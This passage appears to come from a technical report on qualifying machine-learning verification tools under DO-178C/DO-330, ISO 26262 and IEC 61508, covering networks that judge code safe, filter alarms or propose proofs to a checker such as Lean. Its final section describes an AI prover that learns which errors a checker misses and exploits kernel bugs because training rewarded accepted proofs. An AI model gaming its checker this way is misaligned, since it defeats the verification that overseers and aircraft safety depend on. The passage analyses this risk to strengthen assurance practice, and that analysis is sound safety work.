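DO-178C has a companion standard for tools, DO-330. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts using both as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the agency's safety rules. DO-178C assigns software a level based on what its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic, such as a crash) to D (minor). The required tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest, depends on this software level and on what the tool does. The levels below come from the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

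| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and its output also justifies dropping other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error, and replaces only the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

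An analyser that reports "safe" for the repaired program with 100/(x\*x + 7) needs TQL-5 if its answer replaces only a manual review for division by zero. It needs TQL-4 in level A or B software if the developers also use that answer to justify leaving out a run-time test for a zero divisor.

For TQL-5, developers mainly have to state what the tool must do in their project and test that it does it. Higher levels require more and more evidence about how the tool itself was specified, designed and tested. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 was based on the text of DO-178, so qualifying a tool at the top levels is much like getting aircraft software approved.

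Safety standards are less strict for tools that can only miss errors than for tools that can insert them, because a tool that misses errors does harm only when the program already contains one. If one program in 100 contains a certain error, and the tool independently misses it one time in 100, the error gets past the tool in one program in 10,000. A code generator that inserts the error one time in 100 would put it into 100 times as many programs.

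DO-178C also has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which requires developers to justify that each formal analysis method is sound. Measured accuracy doesn't meet this requirement. To rely on a network's direct answers, developers would have to present them as a kind of check other than formal analysis.

### Cars and industrial equipment

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a tool needs no qualification if a fault in it could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor leave one undetected. Otherwise, developers must judge how likely they are to prevent the tool's mistakes or catch them later.

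| Confidence that mistakes will be prevented or caught | Tool confidence level | Qualification needed? |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | No |
| Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Low | TCL3 | Yes, with the strongest evidence |

The same analyser can therefore need a lot of evidence in one project and none in another, where later tests would expose its mistakes. ISO 26262 accepts four kinds of evidence: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the tool was developed, validation tests, and development of the tool to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most safety-critical functions, it recommends the last two most strongly.

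IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 builds on, sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, can't affect the running software. T2 tools, such as analysers, can miss errors in the software but can't introduce them, while T3 tools, such as compilers, can introduce them. For T2 and T3 tools, developers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail, then guard against those failures. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification.

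### Three designs under these rules

The next table shows how the rules apply to three of the positions a learned component can have in a tool, assuming that the software is safety-critical and nobody checks the tool's final answer.

| Design | Aircraft | Cars | IEC 61508 | Does the network need qualification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network answers "safe" directly | TQL-5, or up to TQL-4 if it replaces other checks too | TCL3 | T2 | Yes |
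| A network deletes alarms from a sound analyser | The same, for both the network and the analyser | TCL3 for both | T2 for both | Yes |
| A network proposes proofs to a checker | The same, for the checker only | TCL3 for the checker, TCL1 for the network | T2 for the checker | No |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) supports this distinction in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) says that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If nobody checks an output that safety depends on, EASA wants the tool to be qualified, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater.

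A network that filters alarms needs qualification because each deletion is an unchecked claim that the code is safe. Engineers could review every deletion instead, but that would remove most of the benefit. A network that only sorts alarms by urgency wouldn't need qualification as long as engineers review the whole list. EVIDENT falls in between because it dismisses an alarm only after a sound analyser has proved a small test program safe. The analyser would need qualification, and so would the checks on the test program, since a test program that leaves out a dangerous run can hide a real bug.

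A network that proposes proofs avoids qualification only if it produces nothing else. If it also writes the specification, someone has to review the specification independently. If it writes the program, its output becomes part of the aircraft's software, and the network would need qualification at TQL-1 for level A software unless the developers verified the code by other means. A proof could supply part of that verification, but only for the properties it covers.

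Qualifying the checker looks manageable, because a kernel is small and has a precisely defined job. Keeping it qualified could take more work, because when a qualified tool changes, its users have to analyse the effects and may have to repeat some of the tests. Lean had four releases with kernel fixes between July 22 and August 21, 2026. An aircraft project using Lean would have had to assess each release, or keep using a version with known bugs and show that those bugs couldn't affect its proofs.

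### Why a trained model is hard to qualify

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), by engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the main obstacles to certifying machine learning for aircraft. Conventional standards assume that developers write down what software should do and can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network's behavior comes from its training data, and nobody can point to the weights that implement a given requirement.

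Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, also doesn't work for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have run, because code that no test has run may contain an error. In a neural network, every input involves every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

Bezzecchi and colleagues write about networks that run on the aircraft, but DO-330 shares so much with DO-178 that the same obstacles arise for tools at the higher levels. TQL-5 rests mostly on tests against a stated requirement, but that requirement is hard to choose. Developers need the network to warn of every possible division by zero, but a single known miss would show that it doesn't do so. A requirement to miss at most one in 1,000 unsafe programs is easier to test, and about 3,000 independent and representative unsafe programs without a miss would support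 it. The developers would then have to argue that a network meeting this requirement gives at least as much confidence as the check it replaces.

That argument has some merit when the check is a human review. People miss bugs too, as the reviewers of the Suture warnings did with four out of 24, and a network might well miss fewer. But different reviewers tend to make different mistakes, while every copy of a network makes the same ones, so a network's blind spot would affect every project that used the network. For a function where a wrong "safe" verdict could cause a crash, the break-even error rate is probably far lower than 3,000 tests can establish.

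### Guidance on machine learning in 2026

Aviation authorities are writing new rules for machine learning, but most of this work concerns AI that helps fly aircraft or manage air traffic. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

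A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is preparing a standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for aviation systems that contain machine learning. According to the two organizations' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it will exclude the two most critical software levels, A and B. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. By that month, the planned date had moved to the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

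Many AI systems that write proofs are trained partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue of its standard. But if such a system only proposes proofs to a qualified checker, its developers shouldn't need to wait for either issue. An applicant could submit the proofs with the checker's qualification evidence, and how the proofs were found would matter little.

The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function so that they could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with its rules, based on its design, training data and test results. The FAA did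 not relax its usual requirements for the network. The project is a useful precedent for low-risk advice that a pilot can ignore, but it is of little use for judging a verification tool whose missed errors nobody would notice.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's concern that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. The agency wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a network that answers "safe", these measurements would be more informative than a record of careful training, but they would still be statistical.

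Guidance outside aviation deals more directly with tools. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope of ISO/IEC TS 22440 as including the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". According to ELISA's slides, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Accidental errors and deliberate searches

These standards mostly treat a tool's errors as accidents. But a proof search can look for faults in a checker, which weakens several arguments for trusting a qualified checker.

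One argument for trusting a tool is its record of past use. Before 2026, Lean had checked a huge number of proofs by people who were trying to prove true theorems. This was good evidence about ordinary proofs, but it didn't reveal bugs that only very strange definitions could trigger. Tests for TQL-5 have the same weakness, because they show that a tool works in normal use. A version of Lean with all the kernel bugs found in the summer of 2026 could probably have passed them.

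The argument that two things have to go wrong also assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose an AI system keeps rewriting a program until the checking tool accepts it. Only 100 of 10,000 attempts are safe, and the tool accepts all of those. If it also accepts one in 100 unsafe attempts, it lets through 99 of the other 9,900. About half of the accepted programs are then unsafe, even though the tool's error rate has not changed. If the system learned which errors the tool misses, that share would be even higher.

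Security standards don't fully close this gap. Aviation has separate rules on deliberate electronic interference with aircraft, but a prover that exploits a bug because its training rewarded accepted proofs is not an intruder. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves out information security, although the committee has set up a group to work on it.

A defender of the standards can reply that they allow developers to do more. Developers qualify a tool for a stated use, so they could state that the checker will receive proofs from a powerful search, and test it accordingly. For example, they could have the same AI system try to prove False. If a million independent attempts all failed, the chance of success per attempt would be at most about three in a million, at the 95% confidence level. A project that then made 10,000 attempts to prove its own theorems would have at most about a 3% chance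 of hitting a flaw, provided that the system searched no harder for flaws during the project than during the test.

A 3% risk is too high for an aircraft's flight controls, so the developers would need other evidence, such as a consistency proof for the checker or agreement between separately written kernels. The standards allow both. But a developer who does only what TQL-5 requires could meet the rules with a checker that nobody has tried to fool.
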